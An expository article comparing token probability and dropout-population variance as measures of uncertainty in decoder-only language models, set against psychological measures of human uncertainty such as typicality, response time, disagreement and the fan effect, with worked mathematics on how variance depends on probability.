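# Token Probability and Predictive Variance as Measures of Uncertainty in Decoder-Only Language Models

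## Two ways to read uncertainty from a language model

Token probability and predictive variance are two measures of how uncertain a language model is about a word in a text. A language model is a neural network that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next or, in some models, fill a gap. Token probability is the probability assigned to one particular token. Predictive variance measures how much that probability varies across slightly altered versions of the network.

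Given the prompt "A robin is a", a model might assign "bird" a probability of 0.67, which takes one run to compute. To get the variance, we can make 50 copies of the model, switch off a different random tenth or so of the units in each, and give them all the same prompt. If 25 copies assign "bird" 0.62 and the other 25 assign it 0.72, the average is still 0.67, and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is 0.05. If half the copies assigned it 0.37 and half 0.97, the average would still be 0.67, but the standard deviation would be 0.30.

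These invented figures illustrate a real experiment. The prompt comes from *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021), and the 50 altered copies come from *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2023). Both papers examine whether language models behave like people in psychology experiments.

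### Tokens, logits, softmax and entropy

Software cuts a text into tokens before a language model processes it. Tokens are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer one may take several. Misra and colleagues point out that RoBERTa, a model Facebook released in 2019, splits "ostrich" into "ostr" and "ich". After "ostr", the fragment "ich" gets an abnormally high probability, which reflects spelling rather than anything about ostriches. Misra and colleagues avoided this problem by putting the bird in the prompt and measuring the probability of the category word, which is the same word for every bird.

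The last layer of the network produces one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. For GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, that means 50,257 logits, as Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* shows. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the whole set into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(token) = e^(logit of that token) ÷ (sum of e^(logit) over all tokens)

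If the vocabulary contained only "bird", "small" and "tree", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the sum includes every token, raising one token's logit lowers the probability of all the others. For example, raising the logit of "small" from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of "bird" to 0.47, even though the logit of "bird" hasn't changed. A low probability for "bird" may therefore mean only that the sentence could continue in another sensible way.

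Entropy summarises the whole distribution in one number, −Σ p log p, which is the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed. With natural logarithms, the three-token example has an entropy of 0.83. Three equal probabilities would give 1.10, the maximum for three tokens, and complete certainty would give 0. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) divides entropy by its maximum to get a scale from 0 to 1, on which the example scores 0.76. Entropy doesn't depend on which token has which probability, so swapping the probabilities of "bird" and "tree" leaves it at 0.83, while the probability of "bird" falls to 0.09.

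### Decoder-only and encoder-only models

The models in these experiments are transformers, a network design from 2017, and they come in two main types. A decoder-only model, such as GPT, Llama or Mistral, predicts each token using only the tokens before it. It is trained to predict the next token across a huge body of text. To write a sentence, it predicts one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Most well-known large language models are of this type, according to *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Watson and colleagues, 2025). Researchers also call decoder-only models causal language models.

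Encoder-only models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, have a different training task, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes as guessing a hidden word from the words on both sides. They are therefore also called masked language models. In the sentence "the ___ flew away", an encoder-only model can use "flew away" to favour "bird" or "airplane". A decoder-only model at the same position can use only "the", so it has to spread its probability over many nouns.

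BERT's advantage of seeing the words on both sides of a gap mostly disappears with "A robin is a", because the informative words all come before the gap, so the prompt is a fairly even test of both types of model. But BERT and GPT-2 were still trained on different tasks, so a probability of 0.67 may not mean the same thing for both.

### How to make a population of models

The most direct way to get many versions of a model is to train it many times. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained each network on the same data but with different random starting weights and a different data order. They averaged the predictions of the resulting set, called an ensemble, and recommended five networks as a default.

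Ensembles of language models exist, but they are expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the same training recipe with different random numbers, adding 45 runs to five existing ones for a total of ten at each of five model sizes. Accuracy was mostly consistent from run to run, but the runs agreed much less on individual multiple-choice questions. On two sets of science questions, agreement with the first run settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Computing costs kept the largest model in the suite to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is tiny by current standards.

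Monte Carlo dropout is the alternative that takes less computation. Dropout began as a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step to reduce the network's reliance on a few of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015) left it on in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. They ran the same input through the network repeatedly, with a new random set of units switched off each time, and took the mean and variance of the outputs. They argued that a single softmax output can badly overstate how much a network has learned, and sketched a classifier that assigns a point far from all its training data to one class with probability 1.

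A toy calculation shows why switching off units changes a token's probability. In the three-token example, "bird" had a logit of 2. Suppose that a single unit contributes half of it. In a copy without that unit, the logit is 1 and the probability of "bird" falls from 0.67 to 0.42. If ten units contribute 0.2 each instead, losing one leaves a logit of 1.8 and a probability of 0.62. (Real dropout software also rescales the surviving units, which this calculation omits.) The spread across copies therefore depends partly on how widely the network distributes its support for a token, which cannot be determined from the intact model's probability.

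Ordinary Monte Carlo dropout uses each mask only once, so the altered network that processes "A robin is a" never processes "A penguin is a". In a psychology experiment, any difference between robin and penguin would then mix the effect of the bird with random differences between masks. Roberts and colleagues therefore wrote PopulationLM, an open-source tool that generates a set of masks and reuses them for every prompt. Copy 17 of the network, for example, always has the same units switched off, so researchers can compare it with itself across conditions, as they would a human subject. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, had already kept masks consistent across inputs in image classification, partly because it made the scores of different images easier to compare.

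Roberts and colleagues settled on 50 copies and a dropout rate of 0.1. They tried rates up to 0.8 and found that beyond 0.5 every correlation with human behaviour dissolved. If p₁ to p₅₀ are the probabilities that the copies give to "bird", and μ is their mean, the population's standard deviation is

σ = √[ ((p₁ − μ)² + … + (p₅₀ − μ)²) ÷ 50 ]

Because σ tended to grow with μ, they divided σ by μ to get a normalized population uncertainty. For the robin, this is 0.05 ÷ 0.67, or about 0.07.

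All 50 copies come from one training run, so they are less independent than the members of an ensemble. How much this matters would need to be measured using tests with known answers. Roberts and colleagues wrote that nobody knows how closely a dropout population approximates a human group.

### Missing knowledge and open outcomes

Researchers usually want a population so they can separate two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Someone who has never seen the word "dotterel" cannot tell whether a dotterel is a bird, and a dictionary would settle it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with full knowledge, because several outcomes are possible. After "A robin is a", a writer might put "bird" or "small", and no amount of knowledge about robins determines which. Moore and colleagues note that, for language models, researchers usually base the distinction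 on whether the knowledge is absent from the training text or from the prompt.

One model's token probability cannot distinguish an open outcome from disagreement between copies of the model. Suppose a population has two copies and there are two possible words. If both copies give "bird" a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0, because both predict that the words are equally likely. If one copy gives "bird" a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, the average is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5, because each copy puts all its probability on a different word.

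Researchers often make this split with entropy. They take the entropy of the averaged distribution as total uncertainty, take the average of the copies' separate entropies as the aleatoric part, and call the remainder epistemic. The total is 0.69 for both pairs, all of it aleatoric for the pair that agrees and all of it epistemic for the pair that disagrees. Kirsch and colleagues used the remainder to choose which images to have people label. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to single tokens, with 100 dropout samples at a rate of 0.1. The split can mislabel uncertainty, however, because if every copy inherits the same mistake from the same training run, the copies agree and the epistemic part comes out near zero.

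### What population variance leaves out

A chatbot's answer may also change when a user asks the same question twice. This variation comes from the last step, where software draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The network computes the same probabilities each time. If one unchanged model receives the prompt "A robin is a" 100 times and the software draws in proportion to the softmax output, about 67 of the draws will be "bird", give or take five. Moore and colleagues observe that with enough repetitions such counts converge on the token probabilities. For a one-token answer, repeated sampling is therefore a slow way to measure token probability, useful mainly where a company hides the probabilities. It gives no information about what altered copies of the model would do.

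"Variance" can also refer to the variance of activations, the numbers that units inside a network pass to one another. Many transformers compute this variance within a layer to rescale the activations. It measures how much the activations vary in one network during one run. It does not compare predictions from different copies of the network, and a high value does not mean that "bird" is an uncertain answer.

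### The doubt about decoder-only models

In *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (2024), Roberts, Moore and colleagues suggested that variance in decoder-only models "may not capture human-like uncertainty". They had two reasons. In 2023, disagreement among copies of a model had risen for less typical members of a category in encoder-only models but not in decoder-only ones. In 2024, the fan effect, a known effect of human memory, appeared in the token probabilities of two decoder-only models but not in their population variance. If the suggestion is correct, it affects nearly every large language model in use. But it assumes that the spread across copies is the right thing to compare with human uncertainty, and it is unclear whether 50 impaired copies of one network should resemble one person's hesitation or the disagreement among many people.

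The answer matters to researchers who use models as stand-ins for people. Roberts and colleagues proposed that populations of models might one day serve in the early stages of human behaviour studies, to save money and spare human subjects. A researcher who did this might treat the disagreement among 50 copies of a model as a forecast of the disagreement among 50 people. If the two are largely unrelated, the pilot study would misjudge how varied the real answers will be, even if it got the average right. Token probabilities may not predict how people's answers vary either. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia, 2024) compared GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT with the different words people offered for the same gap, and found that the models reproduced the human variety rather poorly.

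It also matters to anyone who shows users a confidence signal. Moore and colleagues give the example of a model that is 60% certain and describes itself as mostly certain, which users may take to mean something nearer 90%. A measure that correlated with human uncertainty might be easier to interpret, since users could apply the expectations they have of other people. Researchers call this correlation uncertainty alignment. It is separate from calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, because people can also be confident and wrong. Similarity to human uncertainty is not always an advantage. Moore and colleagues argue that a model that is uncertain about different things than a person is could compensate for that person's weak spots.

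Token probability requires no extra computation because the model produces it with every prediction. Predictive variance from a population of 50 requires 50 runs and access to the network's internals, which the companies behind closed models do not provide.

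## What psychology measures as uncertainty, and what its theories predict

Psychologists measure human uncertainty in several ways. They time people's answers, ask for ratings, count how many people disagree, and ask one person the same question twice. These measures often agree, but not always. For example, nobody doubts that a penguin is a bird, yet people take longer to confirm this than to confirm that a robin is. Whether a model's uncertainty resembles human uncertainty therefore depends partly on which human measure a researcher compares it with.

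### Response time

In 1952 the psychologist W. E. Hick timed people as they pressed a key to show which of several lamps had lit up. The average time rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so each doubling added about the same delay. The entropy of n equally likely outcomes is also the logarithm of n, which makes response time a natural measure of uncertainty. Moore and colleagues cite Hick when they use average response time to measure the uncertainty of individuals. They measure the uncertainty of a group by the entropy of people's answers.

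Someone deciding whether an olive is a fruit understands the question but has to weigh conflicting considerations, whereas Hick's participants knew the right key as soon as a lamp lit up. In *The construction of categorization judgments*, Koriat and Sorka (2015) showed 33 students 100 pairs of an object and a category. They timed each student's yes-or-no answers and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 for each. Confidence averaged 92 for the faster half of each student's answers and 77 for the slower half. Within each student, the correlation between time and confidence averaged −0.44, so slow answers indicated doubt, but not very reliably.

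People can be slow to answer for reasons other than doubt. In *Associative and similarity-based processes in categorization decisions*, Hampton tried to predict the average categorization times for 531 words from how often people produced each word when asked for examples of its category, how typical they rated it and how familiar it was. A word that rarely comes to mind may take longer to process even if its category is obvious.

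### Typicality ratings

A typicality rating doesn't measure uncertainty directly, because someone can be completely sure that a penguin is an unusual bird. The link between typicality and uncertainty comes from experiments on response speed, many of them by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. In 1973, Rosch found that people verified statements about typical members of a category faster than statements about less typical ones. In a 1975 study, as Medin and Shoben (1988) describe, people identified a picture of a robin faster if they had first seen the word "bird", but the word didn't help them identify atypical birds faster. Roberts and colleagues used Rosch's 1975 ratings, which cover ten categories, as the human data in their 2024 experiments.

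Typicality ratings are also affected by factors that have little to do with whether people accept an item as a category member. *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) found that people were less willing to call whales, porpoises and seals fish than their typicality ratings would suggest, and more willing to call tomatoes and olives fruit. Hampton suspected that appearance had raised the sea mammals' ratings, and that technical definitions had made people more willing to call the tomato a fruit. People also accepted hydra and euglena as animals more often than their ratings predicted, probably because unfamiliarity lowered those ratings.

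### Disagreement and changes of mind

*Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978) reports the classic data on disagreement. Thirty Princeton students decided, in two sessions, whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. Another 24 students rated how typical the items were. The first group agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. On items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed and often changed their minds. According to *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, an online essay, students reversed their answers 22% of the time on intermediate items and less than 3% of the time on the best examples and clear non-members.

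Both disagreement and inconsistency therefore peak in the middle of the typicality range. Hampton's 1998 paper makes it possible to draw the curve, because it fitted an equation to 482 of McCloskey and Glucksberg's items, after adjusting the ratings for differences between categories:

z = −2.91 + 0.57 × typicality

Here z is a position on the standard bell curve, and the predicted share of people who answer yes is the area to its left. If we count yes as 1 and no as 0, the standard deviation of the answers is √[p(1 − p)], where p is the share who say yes. The equation then gives these values:

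| Typicality | Predicted share answering yes | Standard deviation of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99% | 0.11 |
| 7 | 86% | 0.35 |
| 5 | 48% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.10 |

Typicality almost completely determines disagreement in this table, yet the linear correlation between the two columns is close to zero, because disagreement rises and then falls as typicality decreases, and the two trends cancel out. A researcher who tested only clear members and borderline cases would find that disagreement grows as typicality falls, but would find the reverse with borderline cases and non-members. From robin to penguin, disagreement would hardly change, since everyone says that both are birds.

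Real items scatter around the curve. Predicted and observed shares of yes answers correlated at 0.93 overall and 0.85 for the 324 items on which between 5% and 95% of people said yes. The fit was poor for fish, where the share of yes answers ranged from 20% to 90% among candidates with typicality ratings between 5 and 6.

Low typicality slows people down when they accept an item but can make rejecting it easier. In Koriat and Sorka's experiment, students took an average of 3.46 seconds to say yes to typical items and 4.78 seconds to say yes to atypical ones. Saying no took them 5.70 seconds for typical items and 4.61 seconds for atypical ones. These times are long partly because they run until the student clicked a "confirm" box.

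The students answered the same 100 questions seven times over two sessions a week apart, so Koriat and Sorka could compare disagreement between students with each student's inconsistency. Across questions, the average share of other students who gave the same first answer correlated at 0.81 with how often students repeated that answer themselves. Individuals thus tended to change their answers more on questions that divided the group. Average response time correlated at −0.65 with the size of the majority, so students answered more slowly when the group was more divided.

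### Theories in which variation causes the uncertainty

Suppose 60% of a sample say chess is a sport. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, points out two ways this could happen. Each person might be undecided, with a 0.6 probability of saying yes, or 60% might firmly believe that chess is a sport while 40% firmly believe that it isn't. McCloskey and Glucksberg's data suggest a mixture. Their students changed their minds between sessions, but less often than they disagreed with one another. On the intermediate items, 22% of answers changed, whereas about half would have changed if every student had been equally likely to say yes or no and had answered independently each time.

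Population variance would distinguish the two possibilities, just as it distinguishes copies that are all undecided from copies that contradict each other. A survey that asks each person once would find the same 60–40 split in both cases. Population variance therefore differs from disagreement in a survey in that it excludes any hesitation that all the copies share.

Hampton explains categorization with a threshold model. A person judges how similar an item is to a mental summary of the category, called a prototype, and says the item belongs if the similarity passes a threshold. Three things can vary between people, occasions or contexts: how the person pictures the item (chess as a world championship or as a game with the children), what the category brings to mind ("sport" as competition or as physical exertion), and how strict the threshold is. A robin is so similar to the bird prototype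 that ordinary variation never pushes it below the threshold, and a penguin also passes, by a smaller margin. Chess is close to the threshold for sport, so small variations change the answer.

Context can provide such variation. Koriat and Sorka had 36 students read short passages before judging ten borderline items. Passages designed to encourage the less popular answer raised its share to 64%, compared with 42% after neutral passages. Students were also more confident in the answer that the passage favoured.

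The threshold model gives robins and penguins the same final answer, because both pass the threshold. Hampton acknowledges that the model also doesn't explain how people can tell that chess is a borderline sport, since nothing in a single decision based on one threshold indicates that it was close. Hampton proposes that people also know something about how others use the word "sport".

In Koriat and Sorka's explanation, variation arises within a single decision. Under their self-consistency model, a person who is asked whether an olive is a fruit recalls a handful of clues one after another, such as that olives grow on trees or that people don't put them in fruit salad. In the version they simulated, the person stops after three clues in a row favour the same answer, or after seven clues in total, and goes with the majority. Confidence is 1 − √(pq), where p and q are the shares of clues on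 each side and the square root is the standard deviation of the clues. Three clues that all agree give a confidence of 1, while a four-to-three split gives about 0.51. When clues conflict, the person also has to collect more of them, which explains the slower answers.

This is the best reason from psychology to expect variance to behave like human hesitation. People with similar backgrounds draw their clues from a largely shared pool, and differences between samples produce both individual doubt and group disagreement. A dropout population is similar because its copies share one set of trained weights and each uses a different subset of the units. The comparison is loose, however, because a person in the simulation uses between three and seven clues, while a copy with a dropout rate of 0.1 keeps about nine-tenths of its units, so any two copies use mostly the same units.

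### The fan effect

The fan effect was the other human benchmark for the claim about decoder-only models. John Anderson discovered it in 1974 in experiments where people memorised sentences that put a person in a place, such as "The lawyer is in the park". They were later shown sentences and asked whether they had studied each one. The fan of "lawyer" is the number of studied facts that mention the lawyer. When the person or place in a sentence had a higher fan, people took longer both to recognise studied sentences and to reject new pairings of familiar people and places.

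In 1999, Anderson and Lynne Reder defended an explanation based on ACT-R, a computational theory of human memory and thought. In ACT-R, each fact has an activation, which determines how easily a person can retrieve it. The words in a test sentence are cues that add to the activation of facts connected to them, but a cue connected to many facts adds less to each.

The strength of a connection depends on how well the cue predicts the fact. If "lawyer" appears in n facts that are equally likely to be needed, the probability of any one of them given "lawyer" is 1/n. ACT-R takes the logarithm of that probability relative to how likely the fact was without the cue. The logarithm of 1/n is −ln n, and the remaining term becomes a constant, S. The three equations are:

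strength = S − ln(fan)

activation = B + sum of (W × strength) over the cues

retrieval time = F × e^(−activation)

B is the fact's activation before any cue arrives, W is the attention given to a cue, and F converts activation into time. Suppose W is 0.5 for both "lawyer" and "park". If the fan of "lawyer" rises from 1 to 3 and nothing else changes, the strength of its connection to the fact falls by ln 3, or about 1.10. Activation falls by half of this, 0.55, which multiplies retrieval time by e^0.55, or about 1.73. If the fan of "park" also rises from 1 to 3, activation falls by another 0.55 and retrieval takes three times as long as it did originally.

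Response time grows by a smaller proportion than retrieval time, because people also need time to read the sentence and press a key. If retrieval took 0.30 seconds and everything else took 0.80, multiplying retrieval time by 1.73 would increase response time from 1.10 to 1.32 seconds.

None of this requires greater variance in activation. ACT-R models usually add random noise to activation, so the same fact is easier to retrieve on some occasions than on others, but the amount of noise is normally the same for every fact. A higher fan lowers the average activation and leaves its spread unchanged. The spread of retrieval times grows because the same noise changes a slow retrieval time more than a fast one. But the standard deviation and the mean of retrieval times are both multiplied by 1.73, so dividing the standard deviation by the mean, as normalized population uncertainty does with token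 probabilities, would remove the effect.

Roberts and colleagues' doubt about variance therefore rests partly on an assumption that isn't part of ACT-R. They reasoned that the fan effect expresses human uncertainty, so a measure of uncertainty should show it. In ACT-R, however, the effect is a change in an average, so a measure of spread could miss it in people too.

### One scene or several

How facts fit together matters as well as how many there are. Gabriel Radvansky and Rose Zacks reported in 1991 that recognition slowed when one object appeared in several places, but not when several objects appeared in one place. Radvansky's explanation is that people build mental models of situations rather than storing each sentence separately. Three facts that place a piano, a clock and a plant in one hotel lobby need only one model. If the facts instead place the piano in a lobby, a school and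 a church, people need three models, which compete when a test sentence mentions the piano.

With equal weights, the ACT-R equations predict the same slowing in both cases, since the fan is 3 either way. They can produce the asymmetry if people pay more attention to objects than to places. With weights of 0.7 for the object and 0.3 for the place, tripling the object's fan multiplies retrieval time by 2.16, and tripling the place's fan multiplies it by 1.39. *Differential fan effect and attentional focus* (Sohn, Anderson and colleagues, 2004) investigated this explanation in experiments. Radvansky's *The Fan Effect* (1999) had already disputed Anderson and Reder's account, and Roberts and colleagues describe the debate as unresolved.

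In the mental-model account, competition could make performance less consistent as well as slower if different models came to mind first on different trials. Variance would then have a larger role than it has in ACT-R. But the account explains the slowing without this variation, and the main evidence on both sides is average times.

### The fan effect as a form of typicality

In *A Model of Natural Category Structure and its Behavioral Implications*, Silber and Fisher (1989) proposed that the fan effect and typicality have the same source. They used COBWEB, a program that sorts examples one at a time into a tree of categories and records how common each feature is in each category. Fisher had already reproduced typicality effects with it. Silber and Fisher found that the same mechanisms could produce the fan effect if they assumed that the program processes features in parallel.

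The program uses two probabilities. Category validity is the probability of a feature given the category, such as the share of birds that fly. Cue validity is the probability of the category given the feature, such as the share of flying things that are birds. Flying is a fairly good clue that an animal is a bird, but swimming also suggests a fish, which helps explain why a penguin, which swims and cannot fly, is harder to classify. The lawyer who appears in three facts is similar. If each fact is treated as a small category, the cue validity of "lawyer" for any one of them is a third of what it would be with a fan of 1.

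Whether typicality raises or lowers uncertainty depends on the question. A robin shares features with many other birds, which helps when the question is whether it is a bird. But if the question is whether "robin" was on a list of birds, the same overlap could make it easier to confuse with other items. Roberts and colleagues suggest this confusion as a possible reason why typical items might create more uncertainty in recall. Their 2024 prediction that a model would be less sure about typical items in a memory task depends on this explanation.

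The proposal has had little independent testing. *Cobweb* (2024) describes the research program as underexplored beyond the early work on typicality, fan effects and related phenomena. Fisher is also a co-author of the 2024 fan-effect paper. COBWEB shows that one mechanism can produce both effects, but this doesn't establish that human memory works the same way.

### Which model measure matches which human signal

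Token probability matches the average response times in fan experiments more closely than predictive variance does. In ACT-R, retrieval time is proportional to e^(−activation), while softmax makes a token's probability proportional to e^(logit). If we treat the logit as activation, a lower probability corresponds to a slower response. The match is incomplete because the probability also depends on the logits of all the other tokens. Token probability could also correspond to the share of people who choose an answer, since both are probabilities of a particular response.

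A model's entropy over possible answers corresponds most directly to the entropy of the answers a group of people gives. It could also correspond to one person's response time, by analogy with Hick's lamp experiment, but only if the model's distribution resembles the options the person is weighing.

The psychological counterpart of population variance depends on what a copy represents. If each copy represents a different person, the variance corresponds to lasting differences between people, after removing the inconsistency within each one. If the copies represent the same person on different occasions, it corresponds to shifts in that person's inclination to say yes. In both cases, the variance should be highest for borderline items such as chess or bookends, and there is no reason to expect it to rise steadily from robin to penguin. Normalized population uncertainty is harder to match to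 a measure psychologists usually report. The nearest equivalent is the standard deviation of response times divided by their mean. In ACT-R, this ratio would stay the same as the fan increased, at least for the retrieval part of the response.

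## Why probability and variance can disagree: the mathematics

As the two robin populations showed, a population's average probability for a token doesn't determine how much the probability varies across its copies. But variance still depends partly on the average probability, even when switching off units disturbs every prediction equally. A researcher testing whether variance tracks typicality therefore has to work out how much of the result comes from probability alone.

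### One yes-or-no outcome

Suppose we ask only whether the next token is "bird", and count yes as 1 and no as 0. If a copy gives "bird" a probability of p, the outcome it predicts has a variance of p(1 − p). This is 0 when the copy is certain and reaches its maximum, 0.25, when p is 0.5. Now suppose we pick a copy at random and draw an outcome from its prediction. The probability of yes is the population's mean, m, so the outcome has a total variance of m(1 − m). This splits exactly into two parts:

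m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

If m is the average of p, then the average of p(1 − p) is m minus the average of p², and the variance of p is the average of p² minus m². Their sum is m − m². *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) treats the average of p(1 − p) as the aleatoric uncertainty about an outcome and the variance of p as the epistemic uncertainty.

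Both robin populations described earlier had a mean of 0.67, and so a total variance of 0.221. When the copies assigned "bird" a probability of either 0.62 or 0.72, the variance of p was 0.0025, about 1% of the total. When they assigned it either 0.37 or 0.97, the variance of p was 0.09, about 41% of the total. The earlier pairs of copies with a mean of 0.5 had a total variance of 0.25. This variance is all aleatoric when both copies assign 0.5, and all epistemic when one assigns 0 and the other assigns 1.

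### The ceiling on variance

Since the average of p(1 − p) can't be negative, the variance of p can't exceed m(1 − m). The ceiling depends heavily on the mean:

| Mean probability | Largest possible variance | Largest possible standard deviation | Largest possible standard deviation ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.14 | 7.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

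When the mean probability is near 0.5, the copies may all assign the token a probability near 0.5, or half may assign it nearly 0 and half nearly 1. Raw variance can therefore add the most information there. When the mean is near 0 or 1, the copies have little room to differ. Normalized population uncertainty divides the standard deviation by the mean, so its range is widest for improbable tokens instead.

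Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, call the low ceiling on variance near 0 and 1 "boundary suppression". It can hide a large disagreement between the copies. Suppose half the copies give a token a probability of 0.001 and half give it 0.019. The odds differ by a factor of about 19, yet the standard deviation is only 0.009. With the same odds ratio centred on 0.5, the copies would give 0.19 and 0.81, and the standard deviation would be 0.31.

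Toure and Stephens showed the practical harm with a network that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. They ran it 30 times per photograph with different random weights and used the spread of its predictions to decide which photographs to pass to a specialist. They then measured how often the network missed serious disease in the photographs it kept, averaged over every possible share kept. Ranking photographs by the larger of the two serious grades' variances gave a score of 0.606, where lower is safer. Dividing each variance by the mean predicted probability first gave 0.285. The most serious grade had an average predicted probability of only about 0.06, so its raw variance was small even when the runs disagreed about it.

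### The entropy version

The variance formula covers one token at a time. To cover the whole vocabulary, researchers use the entropy split described earlier, which has the same structure:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the copies' predictions + mutual information

Mutual information measures how much we would learn about the next token, on average, by finding out which copy made the prediction. It is 0 if all the copies make the same prediction, because then we learn nothing about the token from knowing which copy made it.

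Toure and Stephens derive a close link between mutual information and variance. Entropy curves downwards as a function of the probabilities, so copies scattered around an average prediction have a lower average entropy than the average prediction itself. The curvature for each token is 1 divided by its probability. If the scatter is small, we can replace the curve with a parabola, which gives

mutual information ≈ ½ × sum over tokens of (variance ÷ mean)

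For the population that gives "bird" 0.62 or 0.72, with all other tokens grouped as "not bird", the approximation and the exact formula both give 0.0057. For the population split between 0 and 1, the approximation gives 0.50 and the exact value is 0.69. In the retina experiment, which had four grades, the approximation and the exact value correlated at 0.988 across 7,948 photographs. With 100 image categories and a dropout population, however, the approximation was 1.89 times too large, because dividing by the mean inflates the contribution of improbable categories. A language model with 50,257 tokens has far more improbable categories, so computing mutual information exactly is safer.

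Roberts and colleagues calculated normalized uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation by the mean, whereas this formula divides the variance by the mean. A token's contribution to mutual information is therefore about half its mean probability times the square of its normalized uncertainty. An improbable token can have a high normalized uncertainty and still contribute almost nothing to the disagreement about the next token.

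Which version is better is debated. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, prefer variance, partly because mutual information isn't at its maximum under complete ignorance. But if complete ignorance means that the copies' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, variance isn't at its maximum either. Both measures are highest when half the copies give a probability of 0 and the other half give 1, in which case the variance is 0.25, compared with 0.083 for the even spread.

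### How probability affects variance

The decompositions allow any variance below the ceiling. To predict the variance of a dropout population, we need to know how dropout changes the prediction. The natural scale for measuring this change is log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The log-odds of "bird" are its logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits, so they can take any value.

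Suppose that switching off units shifts the log-odds of "bird" up or down, with a standard deviation of s across the copies. The curve that converts log-odds into probability has a slope of p(1 − p), so it is steepest at 0.5 and nearly flat near 0 and 1. If the shifts are small, then

standard deviation of p ≈ p(1 − p)s

standard deviation ÷ mean ≈ (1 − p)s

The table applies these formulas to three tokens with s = 0.4, along with the entropy of the yes-or-no outcome:

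| Token probability | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ mean | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.019 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The alteration disturbs all three tokens equally on the log-odds scale, but which token is most uncertain depends on the measure. If low probability means high uncertainty, the order from most to least uncertain, by token probability, is 0.02, 0.50, 0.95, and normalized uncertainty gives the same order. Raw standard deviation and yes-or-no entropy both give 0.50, 0.95, 0.02.

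Ranking by entropy over the whole vocabulary can give yet another order, because entropy depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other tokens. If a token has a probability of 0.02 and one other token has the remaining 0.98, the entropy is 0.10 nats. If 49 other tokens have 0.02 each, it is 3.91 nats.

If s is the same for every prompt, variance can be calculated from token probability and adds no information. Normalized uncertainty could then correlate with typicality only because less typical birds make "bird" less probable. Any new information in the variance must come from differences in s between prompts. We can measure s directly by converting each copy's probability to log-odds and then taking the standard deviation across copies.

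The formula also explains why the standard deviation tended to grow with the mean in Roberts and colleagues' data. Because of this trend, they divided the standard deviation by the mean. For improbable tokens, 1 − p is close to 1, so the standard deviation is close to ps and dividing by the mean approximately recovers s. For probable tokens, the division overcorrects. When p is 0.95 and s is 0.4, it gives 0.02 instead of 0.4.

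The general level of the probabilities can change even the direction of an effect. Suppose a model gives "bird" a probability of 0.67 after "A robin is a" and 0.40 after "A penguin is a", with s = 0.4 for both. The raw standard deviation rises from 0.088 for the robin to 0.096 for the penguin. In a second model with the same s but probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, it falls from 0.084 to 0.036. A researcher could conclude that disagreement grows for unusual birds in one model and shrinks in the other, although the alterations disturbed both models equally. This matters when comparing BERT with GPT-2, because one type of model may generally give the category word a lower probability than the other. Normalized uncertainty is higher for the penguin in both models, and the opposite pattern would require a lower s for the penguin.

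*Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* reports a related overlap in decoder-only models. Mutual information across dropout copies correlated more strongly with the model's loss on the actual next token than with the entropy of its output. That loss is the negative logarithm of the token's probability. The average entropy of the copies correlated more strongly with the output entropy than with the loss. Because estimating mutual information accurately can take hundreds of runs, the paper substitutes the loss from a single run during training.

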